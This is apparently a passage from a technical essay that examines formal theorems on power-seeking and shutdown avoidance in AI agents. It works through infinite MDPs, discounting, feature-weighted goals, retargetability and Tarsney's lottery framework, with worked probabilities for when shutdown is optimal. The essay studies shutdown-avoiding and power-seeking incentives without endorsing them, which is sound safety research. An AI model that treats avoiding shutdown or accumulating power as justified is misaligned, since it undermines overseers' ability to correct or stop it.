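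The agent can't find a good policy by choosing the best action at each step either. From every waiting state, the least upper bound of what the agent can still achieve is 1. Waiting keeps that bound at 1, while stopping yields less, so waiting is strictly better at every step. An agent that chooses this way waits forever, keeping all its options open, and gets the worst possible result. This cannot happen with γ below 1, because waiting then reduces the value of every option.

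Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, attribute the failure to a discontinuity in average reward. They call two policies close when they agree on a long initial stretch of the list of states. With finitely many actions per state, the set of policies is then compact, so an optimal policy exists whenever average reward is a continuous function of the policy. It is not continuous in this chain, because a policy that waits a million times and then stops is very close to one that waits for ever, but the first averages nearly 1 and the second averages 0.

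Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the goal as well as the environment. Xia and colleagues also consider an agent that incurs a cost of 1/i for each step it stays in state i and no cost for moving on. Average cost is now continuous, and moving on forever is optimal. A distribution over goals can therefore include some that have an optimal policy and some that don't.

If the agent may leave a stopping place and move on, a policy with memory can reach an average of 1 by staying a little longer at each successive place, so that the share of steps spent moving approaches zero. A *stationary* policy, whose action depends only on the current state, can't do this because it either stays at the first place where it stops or never stops.

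Another example in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* shows a larger gap between the two kinds of policy. We can picture it as a robot that walks out from its base, earning nothing, and earns 2 per step on the way back. Turning round at distance i succeeds with probability 1 − 1/(4i²); otherwise the robot breaks down for good and earns nothing more. A robot that always turns at the same distance faces the same risk on every trip and is certain to break down eventually, so its average is 0. A robot that goes one step farther on each trip faces ever smaller risks, and it survives for ever with probability 2/π, or about 0.64. If it survives, half of its steps earn 2, so its expected average is also about 0.64, far above that of any stationary policy.

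Turner and colleagues define the agent's options using only stationary deterministic policies. This restriction is harmless in a finite MDP, where at least one such policy is always optimal, but in the robot's environment it excludes every policy worth following.

### Probability that escapes

Theorem 6.13 compares recurrent state distributions, the long-run shares of time that policies spend in each state. For γ below 1, the policy of waiting forever in the chain has a normalised visit distribution that puts weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on the waiting state at step t. These weights always add up to 1, but none is larger than 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the probability therefore moves to states farther and farther along the chain, and the weight on each state goes to zero.

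An agent can lack a recurrent state distribution even if it doesn't travel steadily in one direction. Suppose a robot in an endless corridor moves one step left or right at random, with equal chances. It is certain to return to every spot again and again, but the gaps between visits are so long that the share of time it spends in each spot tends to zero.

Turner and colleagues define an average-optimal policy as one that maximises the product of its recurrent state distribution with the reward function. Suppose an agent chooses a direction once and then walks that way for ever along an infinite line of states, where each state gives a reward of 1 on the right and 0 on the left. The two policies have average rewards of 1 and 0, but both have a recurrent state distribution of zeros, because the agent never returns to a state. The product is therefore zero for both, so both count as average-optimal.

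POWER is affected too. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a one-way corridor in which it can never stop, and every state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. For every γ below 1, a corridor state and shutdown both have a POWER of 1/2. The finite theory calculates POWER at γ = 1 from recurrent state distributions, but here that calculation gives 0 for the corridor and so wrongly ranks it below shutdown.

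The same example shows why the number of states ahead doesn't reliably predict whether shutting down is optimal. The corridor contains infinitely many states, but the agent can't stay in any of them, and the average reward along the corridor is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. Shutting down is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ.

The limit as γ goes to 1 can also fail to exist. Suppose there are two one-way corridors. The left one gives a reward of 1 at steps whose index has an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999 and so on) and 0 at the others. The right one gives 0 at those steps and 1 at the others.

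| γ | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0.997 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9997 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The agent's preference reverses each time it becomes about ten times more far-sighted, and these reversals never stop. Turner and colleagues prove that optimality probability approaches a limit as γ goes to 1 in finite environments. But for this reward function, the optimality probability of going left keeps switching between 0 and 1. The average reward in either corridor doesn't converge either, because each new block of steps is nine times as long as everything before it.

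A finite MDP always has a policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls such a policy *Blackwell-optimal* and notes that it also maximises average reward. Neither the stopping chain nor the pair of corridors has one. In the chain, the optimal policies do approach a limit state by state, because waiting is optimal in each waiting state once γ is close enough to 1, but the limiting policy is to wait for ever.

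Even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, it may not be optimal at γ = 1. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards in which a Blackwell-optimal policy does not maximise average reward. Endless switching can also occur with finitely many states. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies robust MDPs, in which the agent prepares for the worst transition probabilities in some set, and constructs a robust MDP in which the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

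Researchers usually restore the average-reward theory by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that it keeps returning to some central group of states. These assumptions suit queues and inventories, but many exclude permanent shutdown. In *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, Yu (2021) proves that the best average cost is the same from almost every state. The most important condition for this result is that some policy can reach each set of states of positive measure with certainty, which an agent that has permanently shut down can't do.

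Sennott's *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* also develops a theory for problems in which the best average reward is the same from every state. She motivates it with a result for finite environments, where this holds exactly when the discounted values of any two states differ by at most a fixed amount for all γ. If shutdown gives a reward of 0.2 per step and another final state gives 0.9, their values differ by 0.7/(1 − γ), which is 70 at γ = 0.99 and 700 at γ = 0.999, so the condition fails.

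We therefore can't extend Theorem 6.13 to infinite environments with an inescapable shutdown state just by replacing "finite" with "countable and well behaved". A generalisation would need to compare the averages that policies achieve, or the least upper bounds of those averages, instead of shares of time in particular states.

### The effective horizon

A discount rate below 1 removes most of these problems. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step H onwards is worth at most

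(1 − γ) × (γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = γᴴ

in normalised value. At γ = 0.99, this falls below 0.01 after 459 steps. We can call this number the effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.01.

| γ | Effective horizon | Positions within it in an endless two-way corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 9,205 |

If each state has finitely many actions and each action has finitely many possible results, the agent can reach only finitely many states within the horizon. We can then build a finite model of the infinite environment by keeping the states that the agent can reach in fewer than H steps and sending every move out of this set to one extra state that gives zero reward forever. This change lowers the value of any policy by at most γᴴ. So if one action beats another by more than 0.01 in the finite model, it also beats it in the infinite environment.

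The finite model may still be enormous. On an endless square grid, a robot that moves one square per step can reach any of 420,445 squares in fewer than 459 steps. If the path instead splits in two at every step and the branches never rejoin, there are about 10¹³⁸ states. But the model is finite, so its orbits are finite and every reward function has an optimal policy.

Copies are still hard to find because their delays have to match when γ is below 1. Theorem 6.13 removes this requirement only at γ = 1, where an infinite environment may have no recurrent state distributions or optimal policies. An analyst therefore cannot use both the easier symmetry condition and the effective horizon in an endless environment.

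Discounting does not reduce the number of options that are equally close. If infinitely many final states are one step away, they are all within the horizon at every γ, and exchangeable rewards still produce ties between infinite groups. In a continuous space, we also have to merge neighbouring states. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) does this for a compact state space by dividing it into finitely many parts and solving the resulting finite problem. The approximation relies on continuity, so a reward function with a short length scale needs a finer division.

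### Shutdown against an endless row of rooms

To calculate how the tendency to avoid shutdown changes as the environment grows while γ stays fixed, suppose an agent can shut down at once or walk along an endless corridor with one room at each step. Entering room n takes n steps longer than shutting down. The agent can't leave a room or restart after shutting down. The rewards for shutdown and for each room are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and walking gives zero reward.

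Let U₀ be the reward at shutdown and Uₙ the reward in room n. Measured from the moment at which the agent could have shut down, shutdown is worth U₀ and room n is worth γⁿUₙ. Since γⁿ shrinks to zero, some option is always best, unlike in the undiscounted case. Shutting down at once is best if U₀ is at least as large as γⁿUₙ for every n. The probability of this takes four steps to find:

1. Fix U₀ = u. Room n is no better than shutdown with probability u/γⁿ if u is below γⁿ. If u is at least γⁿ, room n can never be better, and this probability is 1.
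2. Suppose u lies between γᵐ⁺¹ and γᵐ. Only rooms 1 to m can then beat shutdown. The probability that none of them does is the product of u/γ, u/γ², and so on up to u/γᵐ, which is uᵐ/γ^(m(m+1)/2).
3. Integrating this over u from γᵐ⁺¹ to γᵐ gives (γ^(m(m+1)/2) − γ^((m+1)(m+2)/2))/(m + 1).
4. Adding the results for every range of u gives

P(shut down at once) = Σ (γ^(m(m+1)/2) − γ^((m+1)(m+2)/2))/(m + 1), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

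The probability that shutdown is optimal is about 0.73 at γ = 0.5, 0.36 at γ = 0.9 and 0.12 at γ = 0.99. A very short-sighted agent therefore usually prefers to shut down, even though infinitely many alternatives lie ahead of it. At γ = 0.99 most goals oppose shutdown, but the endless row of rooms has only about as much effect as seven alternatives available without delay, which would give a probability of 1/8.

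If the corridor ends after N rooms, the sum stops at m = N − 1 and we add γ^(N(N+1)/2)/(N + 1) for the remaining values of u. The next table uses γ = 0.99 and compares the result with a choice in which no room has extra delay.

| Rooms | Shutdown is best, rooms along a corridor | Shutdown is best, no extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.265 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
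| 100 | 0.121 | 0.010 |
| infinitely many | 0.121 | 0 |

The first few rooms matter almost as much as they would without a delay. Rooms beyond about the 30th make no visible difference to the probability, although the effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is 459 steps. A room 100 steps away is worth at most 0.37, and by then the agent has almost certainly passed something better. To change the probability substantially, we have to change γ. For γ near 1 the probability is roughly 1.25 × √(1 − γ), so halving it requires dividing 1 − γ by four.

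Turner and colleagues suggest that power-seeking incentives are probably stronger in more complex environments, because these usually offer many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few for it not to be. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the later theorem, with its n-to-1 ratios, as showing that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. The corridor doesn't contradict that theorem. When delay matters, room 10 and room 200 are not copies of shutdown, so swapping shutdown's reward with either room's doesn't guarantee that the agent changes its choice, and the ratio doesn't grow with the number of rooms.

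The corridor limits the informal suggestion because an environment can become more complex by getting deeper or wider, and at a fixed γ these have different effects. Suppose the corridor forks at every step, so that there are 2 rooms one step away, 4 two steps away, 8 three steps away and so on. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is then best with probability 0.05 instead of 0.12. If a thousand rooms are all one step away, the probability is about 0.011.

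Shutdown beats every alternative that takes at least one step longer whenever its reward is above γ, because those alternatives are worth at most γ. With uniform rewards, immediate shutdown is therefore optimal with probability at least 1 − γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99, regardless of how many rooms there are or how the corridors connect them.

These figures depend on the reward distribution, whereas the undiscounted 1/(N + 1) was the same for every continuous distribution. If rewards are uniform between 0.9 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no room can be worth more than 0.9, so shutting down at once is always optimal. With exponentially distributed rewards and infinitely many rooms one step away, some room is certain to be better than shutdown. The reward for walking also matters, because an agent that earned something in the corridor would lose less by delaying.

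Turner has become sceptical that we can learn much about real systems from such calculations. In 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, his blog post on the stronger tendencies. He stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies are not optimal and because a reward function in reinforcement learning serves to update a network during training, so we shouldn't treat it as the trained system's goal.

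## Goals described by finitely many features or parameters

The reward functions considered so far could give every state its own number, so an environment with infinitely many states had infinitely many numbers to permute. People rarely specify goals by assigning a number to each state. A program that plays football gets points for touchdowns, and a delivery robot might gain points for each parcel and lose some for the energy it uses. If a goal depends on only d numbers, we can permute those instead, in at most d! ways, however many states the environment has.

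The simplest version describes each state s by a list of d *features*, φ(s), and makes the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

The weights w represent the goal. A policy that visits s₀, s₁, s₂, … collects a total discounted reward of w · F, where

F = φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

F replaces the visit distribution and has d entries however many states there are. Features also distinguish the previous section's two agents, one walking left for ever and the other right, whose recurrent state distributions are both all zeros. If the only feature is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, its long-run average is 1 for the agent walking right and 0 for the other. But a feature's average can still oscillate for ever, as the reward did in the two corridors whose ranking kept reversing, and an agent still has no best option if it can get closer and closer to the best F without reaching it.

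### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, used earlier for permutations of finitely many states, applies to any parameter θ that we can permute. The parameter could be a list of feature weights, but it doesn't have to be a goal.

As before, if n permutations retarget a procedure from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour B as favour A. At least n/(n + 1) of every orbit therefore favours B or is tied. A procedure is *simply retargetable* if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. This guarantees only that at least as many parameters in each orbit favour B as favour A.

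In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and goes for the fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives a ratio of 5 to 1 for survival. But this ratio comes entirely from how the rule is written, since a rule that sent Pac-Man to the ghost on the numbers 1 to 5 would give a ratio of 5 to 1 for death in the same game.

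The more interesting cases are procedures that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Turner and Tadepalli prove that all of these favour the larger set if it contains n copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose Pac-Man can end at a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and we assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to them in each of the six possible ways:

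| Decision rule | Favours fruit | Favours death | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random, in proportion to e^utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among utilities of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The last rule, satisficing, meets the 2-to-1 requirement only because no arrangement favours death. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks a final state at random also meets it, since two of the three final states are fruit.

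Turner and Tadepalli also let the analyst restrict θ to a set Θ of plausible parameters and count only the part of each orbit inside Θ. Any permutation that retargets a parameter must then keep it inside Θ. If designers always give the largest weight to obeying a shutdown command, swapping that weight with another gives a parameter outside Θ, so the theorem does not apply to their agents.

The theorem allows infinite environments, but the paper that presents it says it is unclear how to apply the theorem when there are infinitely many states and the agent observes only part of the current state.

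### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's longest example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Learning algorithms long struggled with it because rewards are rare.

The analysis starts with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. If each action has its own reward, swapping the reward for "down" with each of the others gives a ratio of 4 to 1 against moving down. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same ratio for a simple learner that tries actions for 100 rounds and then keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. If the learner explores with probability ε in each round, it finds the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92 for ε = 0.1.

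Now suppose every first move except "down" is fatal. Most reward functions over actions then favour a fatal move, by 4 to 1, while most reward functions over states favour moving down and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli raise this case and suggest that retargeting an agent between actions is less worrying and less useful than retargeting it between final outcomes. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which goals people will give to agents, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

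They next consider an agent whose reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Some screens are possible only if the agent has left the first room. If these outnumber all other reachable screens by at least n to 1, then reward functions for which the optimal agent leaves the room outnumber those for which it stays by at least n to 1. The proof allows for agents that leave and come back. They do not count the screens, but n is plausibly large, because leaving the room allows many more combinations of scores, items and surroundings.

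The version with features gives each of the four kinds of item a weight and rewards the agent for what it holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the others gives a ratio of at least 3 to 1 for leaving. The ratio no longer depends on the number of screens, even if there are infinitely many.

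For agents trained by reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli have to argue less formally. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so changing the reward weights can't retarget it to the items outside. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can fetch a sword, so swapping the reward weights of the key and the sword can change where it goes. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, to be more retargetable still. From this they infer that better training algorithms will produce stronger tendencies. They label as speculation the further claim that advanced training would produce power-seeking policies for most reward settings. That claim depends on different rewards during training producing different internal goals.

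They also conjecture that if a sequence of procedures converges to one with an n-to-1 tendency, then under mild conditions all procedures after some point in the sequence have it too. Those conditions would have to exclude ties. Suppose the limiting procedure picks A and B with probability 1/2 each whatever its parameter, and the procedure after t steps of computation picks A with probability 1/2 + 1/t. The limit satisfies the definition of "most", but every procedure in the sequence favours A. Even without ties, if there are infinitely many orbits, the number of steps required for the tendency to hold may differ between orbits.

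### When features respect the environment's symmetries

An environment can have the symmetry that the finite theorem needs even when its features lack that symmetry. Turner showed this with small gridworlds in which an agent maximises its average reward and can stay in any square.

In one example, an agent that goes left can stay on an unmarked square or a triangle, and an agent that goes right can stay on an unmarked square, a circle or a star. Three features record which shape the agent is on, if any. Swapping the triangle's weight with the circle's or the star's turns any goal that favours going left into one that favours going right, so at least two thirds of every orbit favours right or is tied. Permuting the rewards of individual squares guarantees this for only half of each orbit, because only one non-overlapping copy of the two left squares fits within the three right squares.

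The shape features work because they respect a symmetry of the environment. Let σ swap the triangle's square with the circle's, and the unmarked left square with the unmarked right one. Let P swap the list entries for triangle and circle. Then

φ(σ(s)) = P φ(s) for every state s

The condition is that swapping the states and then reading off the features gives the same list as reading off the features and then swapping those features. When this holds, a copy among states becomes a copy among features. The condition also makes sense for infinitely many states.

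In another gridworld, the features are the coordinates x and y. Going left from (0, 0) leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sides have the same layout, so a permutation of states can exchange them. But this changes the sign of both coordinates, which permuting the features can't do. Swapping x with y turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which is on neither side. The agent goes left if both feature weights are −1 and right if both are 1. Each of these weight vectors is alone in its orbit, because swapping equal weights changes nothing, so neither direction is at least as good for most members of every orbit.

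We could restore the symmetry by allowing sign changes as well as permutations. Replacing w with −w exchanges left and right, so in each enlarged orbit as many members favour left as favour right. But this assumes that designers are as likely to penalise a feature as to reward it.

Whether that is plausible depends on the task. Turner considers an agent in the strategy game *StarCraft II* whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has left at the end. If some resource has a positive weight, a capable agent gathers as much of it as possible. If all the weights are negative, the agent gets rid of what it has and has no incentive to avoid losing. Permuting the weights never turns an all-negative goal into one with a positive weight, so the conclusion depends on which signs designers might choose.

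### Reachable sets in a continuous space

Linear rewards can be easier to analyse in a continuous space than the random fields considered earlier, and they make it clear why the number of reachable points no longer matters.

Suppose the only feature is a robot's position x on a line. The robot's reward is wx, where w is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the robot shuts down, it stays at x = 2. If it stays on, it can stop anywhere from 0 to 1.

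- If w = 1, shutdown is worth 2 and the best alternative is worth 1.
- If w = −1, shutdown is worth −2 and the best alternative is worth 0.

Shutdown and staying on are each optimal with probability 1/2, although shutdown contains a single point and staying on contains uncountably many. Staying on has more POWER. Its best available reward averages 1/2, compared with 0 for shutdown, because only a robot that stays on can adapt its position to its goal. If we moved the shutdown point to x = 1/2, shutdown would never be optimal.

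In the plane, suppose the robot prefers to be as far as possible in some direction, and all directions are equally likely. If it stays on, it can reach any point in a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and the best of these points is worth r whatever the direction. A shutdown point at distance 2r is worth 2r cos θ, where θ is the angle between the preferred direction and the direction of that point. Shutdown is better when cos θ is above 1/2, so when θ is less than 60 degrees on either side, which has probability 120/360 = 1/3. The probability is 0.14 for a shutdown point at distance 1.1r and 0.47 for one at 10r. A shutdown point inside the disc is worth less than r in every direction, so shutdown is never better in that case.

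With linear reward, the best outcome depends on the outline of the reachable set. If the set is closed and bounded, some *extreme point* always has the highest reward. The extreme points are the corners and curved edges of the set's convex hull, the shape that a rubber band stretched around the set would enclose. The extreme points of the interval from 0 to 1 are its two ends, and those of a disc form its whole boundary circle. In a rectangular room they are the four corners, and each corner has the highest reward for a quarter of all reward directions. A quarter of the robot's possible goals therefore favour shutdown if it shuts down by parking in one corner, but none do if the shutdown point is in the middle of the room.

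One part of the finite theorem still holds for reachable sets of any size. Suppose shutdown is a single point z in feature space, and that w and −w are equally likely. If shutdown beats every alternative x under w, then w · z > w · x, so −w · x > −w · z and every alternative beats shutdown under −w. Shutdown therefore beats every alternative with probability at most 1/2. This is the swap argument with a change of sign instead of a permutation. The argument fails if shutdown can happen at several points. For example, if shutdown can happen at −2 and 2, one of those points beats every point in the interval from 0 to 1 whenever w is nonzero.

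The number of features can affect the result, but not in a consistent way. In the next table, the alternatives fill a ball of radius r in d dimensions, and the direction of preference is again uniformly distributed.

| Features | Shutdown wins if it is at distance 2r | Shutdown wins if it scores 2r on every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

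In the middle column, adding features has much the same effect as adding alternatives, because shutdown stands out in only one direction while the ball extends in all of them. Adding features matters much less in the last column, where shutdown stands out on every feature.

### What the choice of features assumes

Permuting d weights makes the orbits finite again, but someone has to choose the features and their units. Changing the units doesn't change which places the robot can reach, but it can change how often shutdown is optimal. With the shutdown point at (2r, 0) and the disc of radius r, a uniformly random direction makes shutdown optimal with probability 0.33. If we record the vertical position in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger, and a uniformly random direction in the new coordinates makes shutdown optimal with probability 0.05. With units ten times as large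 as the original ones, the probability is 0.48.

Adding a feature can change the result as much as rescaling one. Suppose a robot stops at a position x in a corridor from 0 to 1, and shuts down if x is between 0.4 and 0.6. A reward that is linear in x is highest at one end of the corridor, so shutdown is never optimal. If we add x² as a second feature and choose the direction of the weight vector uniformly, some rewards peak between 0.4 and 0.6, and shutdown is optimal with probability 0.03.

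Turner gives a more extreme example in which the only two features are "the agent is dead" and "the agent is alive". Swapping their weights gives a ratio of 1 to 1, even where permuting the rewards of individual states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1.

He also points out that the tendency disappears if goals can depend on the agent's complete record of actions and observations. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, "up" and "down", two times. Pressing "down" first kills it, and the second press then has no effect. Pressing "up" first lets it choose between two places. Both first presses lead to two possible records, because a dead agent's record can still list either button for the second press. Equally many goals therefore favour living and dying. If goals depend only on the agent's observations, there is one possible record after death and two after survival, so survival is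 favoured 2 to 1.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness against the original theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only carries out harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. He has some sympathy for the second answer, but thinks that anyone who gives it abandons the counting argument against shutdown.

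Features make the second answer precise. If all the states in Dreamland have the same features, every choice of weights gives them the same reward, and Dreamland counts as one option however large it is. Thorstad is right that this gives up counting states. An argument that counts feature weights can still work, but it has to treat the world outside Dreamland the same way, so a thousand rooms that differ only in ways the features don't record also count as one option.

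### Permuting a network or its training data

A neural network also has finitely many parameters, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that their theorem might somehow apply to training networks outside reinforcement learning. The theorem's count would be meaningful in practice only if training were about equally likely to produce each of the permuted networks.

Before training, every rearrangement of the weights within a layer is often equally likely, because developers commonly draw them independently from one distribution. Training then adjusts each weight in response to the others. With standard layers and training methods, one symmetry survives: the hidden units of a layer can be relabelled if each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. But the relabelled network gives the same output for every input, so this permutation can't turn an agent that favours shutdown into one that avoids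 it. Other permutations do change behaviour, but the symmetry of the starting weights gives no reason to think training produces the original and permuted networks equally often. Shuffling all the weights of a trained network would more likely make it incompetent than give it a different goal.

A more realistic way to retarget a system is to change its training data. Swapping which outcomes the trainers label as approved is a way to specify a different goal, while reordering the examples usually isn't, though it may change the result a little. Trainers choose these labels deliberately, however, so some assignments are far more likely than others.

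Thorstad makes this objection with the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, and adding more crimes to the list increases that share. But a longer list of possible crimes hardly makes it more likely that this person would have grown up to prefer one. Similarly, Thorstad thinks a highly intelligent system with reasonable training data could reliably learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

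The example shows that giving every permutation equal weight needs to be justified. It is weaker evidence about what training produces, because Thorstad relies on an analogy with human upbringing and doesn't measure how often trained systems have goals that favour shutdown.

Retargetability is easier to test. A developer can swap two rewards in a simulated game, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Even if it always did, the test would show only that each reward setting produces its own behaviour, not how often developers would choose each setting. The n-to-1 ratio becomes a probability only if they choose all the settings in an orbit equally often.

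## Comparisons that need no distribution over goals

Some comparisons between actions come out the same way for every goal, so it doesn't matter how often designers choose each one.

### Keeping every option at no cost

Let Small and Large be the sets of outcomes available after two different actions, and suppose Large includes everything in Small. For any goal, let V(x) be the value it gives to outcome x.

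1. Each x in Small is also in Large, so V(x) is at most the least upper bound of V over Large.
2. This holds for every x in Small, so the least upper bound over Small is no higher than the one over Large.

The action that leads to Large is therefore at least as good for every goal. The proof uses no permutations, volumes or probabilities, and it doesn't require a best outcome to exist, so it works for a finite list of states, an infinite list or a continuum.

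The condition is hard to meet because an outcome has to cover everything that might matter to the agent, including delays and whatever happens on the way. An agent that postpones shutdown by one step collects a different reward at that step, so when γ is below 1, staying on doesn't quite include shutting down now. The loss is small, however. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the off switch will still work one step later, waiting that step lowers normalised value by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99, whatever the reward function. But these losses add up if the agent keeps waiting. The result also applies only to keeping the switch within reach. An agent that disables the switch gives up an outcome, and inclusion then can't show whether this is worthwhile.

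Most ways of gaining power have a drawback of this kind, because they use up money or time or close off other options. If an agent loses c more by choosing Large than by choosing Small, Large is still worth at least as much as Small minus c for every goal, but whether the extra options make up for the loss depends on the goal. Thorstad stresses that even if power would help with many of an agent's goals, the agent may not be willing to sacrifice its other goals to get it.

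### Lotteries and random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, bases a theory of power on sets of options. The agent moves through a finite *decision tree*. It chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines the branch at others, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, possibly at random, so it leads to a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, the more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has.

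The agent's goal is a utility function that assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks a lottery with the highest expected utility. Unlike an MDP, this setting has no intermediate rewards or discounting.

Tarsney calls a utility function *randomly generated* if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*, so swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is.
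- It is *regular*, so every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*, so there is no chance that all outcomes have the same utility.

A result has to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions. Suppose an agent with such a goal chooses between two positions in a tree and breaks ties at random. A ranking of positions is *weakly* instrumentally convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that one with probability 1.

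### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney compares positions in four ways. Under *inclusion*, the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, and at least one more. Under *interiority*, the weaker position's lotteries all lie in the interior of the stronger one's set. The other two relations are the same except that they first allow a permutation of the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do when they look for copies.

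| Stronger position by | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | more than half the time |
| Interiority | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | at least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | more than half the time |

Suppose the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, and at least one more. The weaker position's lotteries form a closed, convex set, so a flat surface separates the extra lottery from all of them. This surface gives a utility function that ranks the extra lottery strictly above the others. Small changes to the utilities preserve that ranking, so the utility functions under which the stronger position is strictly better form a set with positive volume, and regularity gives this set positive probability. The weaker position is never strictly better. For example, suppose one position guarantees outcome A and the other offers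 a choice between A and B. An agent without ties between outcomes strictly prefers the second position half the time and is otherwise indifferent and tosses a coin, so it chooses the second position with probability 3/4.

If the weaker position's lotteries all lie in the interior of the stronger position's set, the stronger position is strictly better under every non-uniform utility function. From the stronger position, the agent can adjust the weaker position's best lottery slightly in any direction. It can therefore improve that lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

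No position is stronger than shutdown by interiority if shutdown leads to one outcome with certainty, as in most of the earlier examples. A lottery in the interior must give every outcome positive probability, because otherwise a small change could make one of the probabilities negative. An agent whose favourite outcome is shutdown would gain nothing from being in another position.

Permuted inclusion gives only a weak result, by much the same swap argument as in the finite theorem. The stronger position offers lotteries beyond its permuted copy of the weaker position's, but these may not make the agent more likely to choose it. In an example from Tarsney, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down confers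 more power. Yet the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down when it prefers the second, so each direction is equally likely.

Permuted interiority breaks such ties. The proof finds a utility function that gives equal value to the weaker position and its permuted copy. Since the copy lies in the interior of the stronger position's set, the stronger position is strictly better than both. A slight change to the utilities makes the weaker position better than its copy but still worse than the stronger position. These utility functions make the otherwise equal odds favour the stronger position.

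For example, suppose the weaker position gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The stronger position starts from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If the utilities are IID uniform, the agent chooses the stronger position with probability 7/12, or about 0.58. An agent that cares only about the second outcome still chooses the weaker position.

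### Survival, information and the price of power

Tarsney argues that inclusion covers some of the goals usually called instrumentally convergent. An agent that survives can do nothing, which with some idealisation leads to the same lottery as its destruction. An agent that acquires free information can ignore it, so it loses no lotteries. The second argument seems safer, because an idle agent may still affect what people do, and an agent that wants to be off doesn't achieve that by being idle.

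The philosopher J. D. Gallow objects that showing that power is useful is uninteresting if power, by definition, has no drawbacks. In reply, Tarsney points out that an agent that strictly prefers a stronger position will also accept some drawbacks or risk to reach it.

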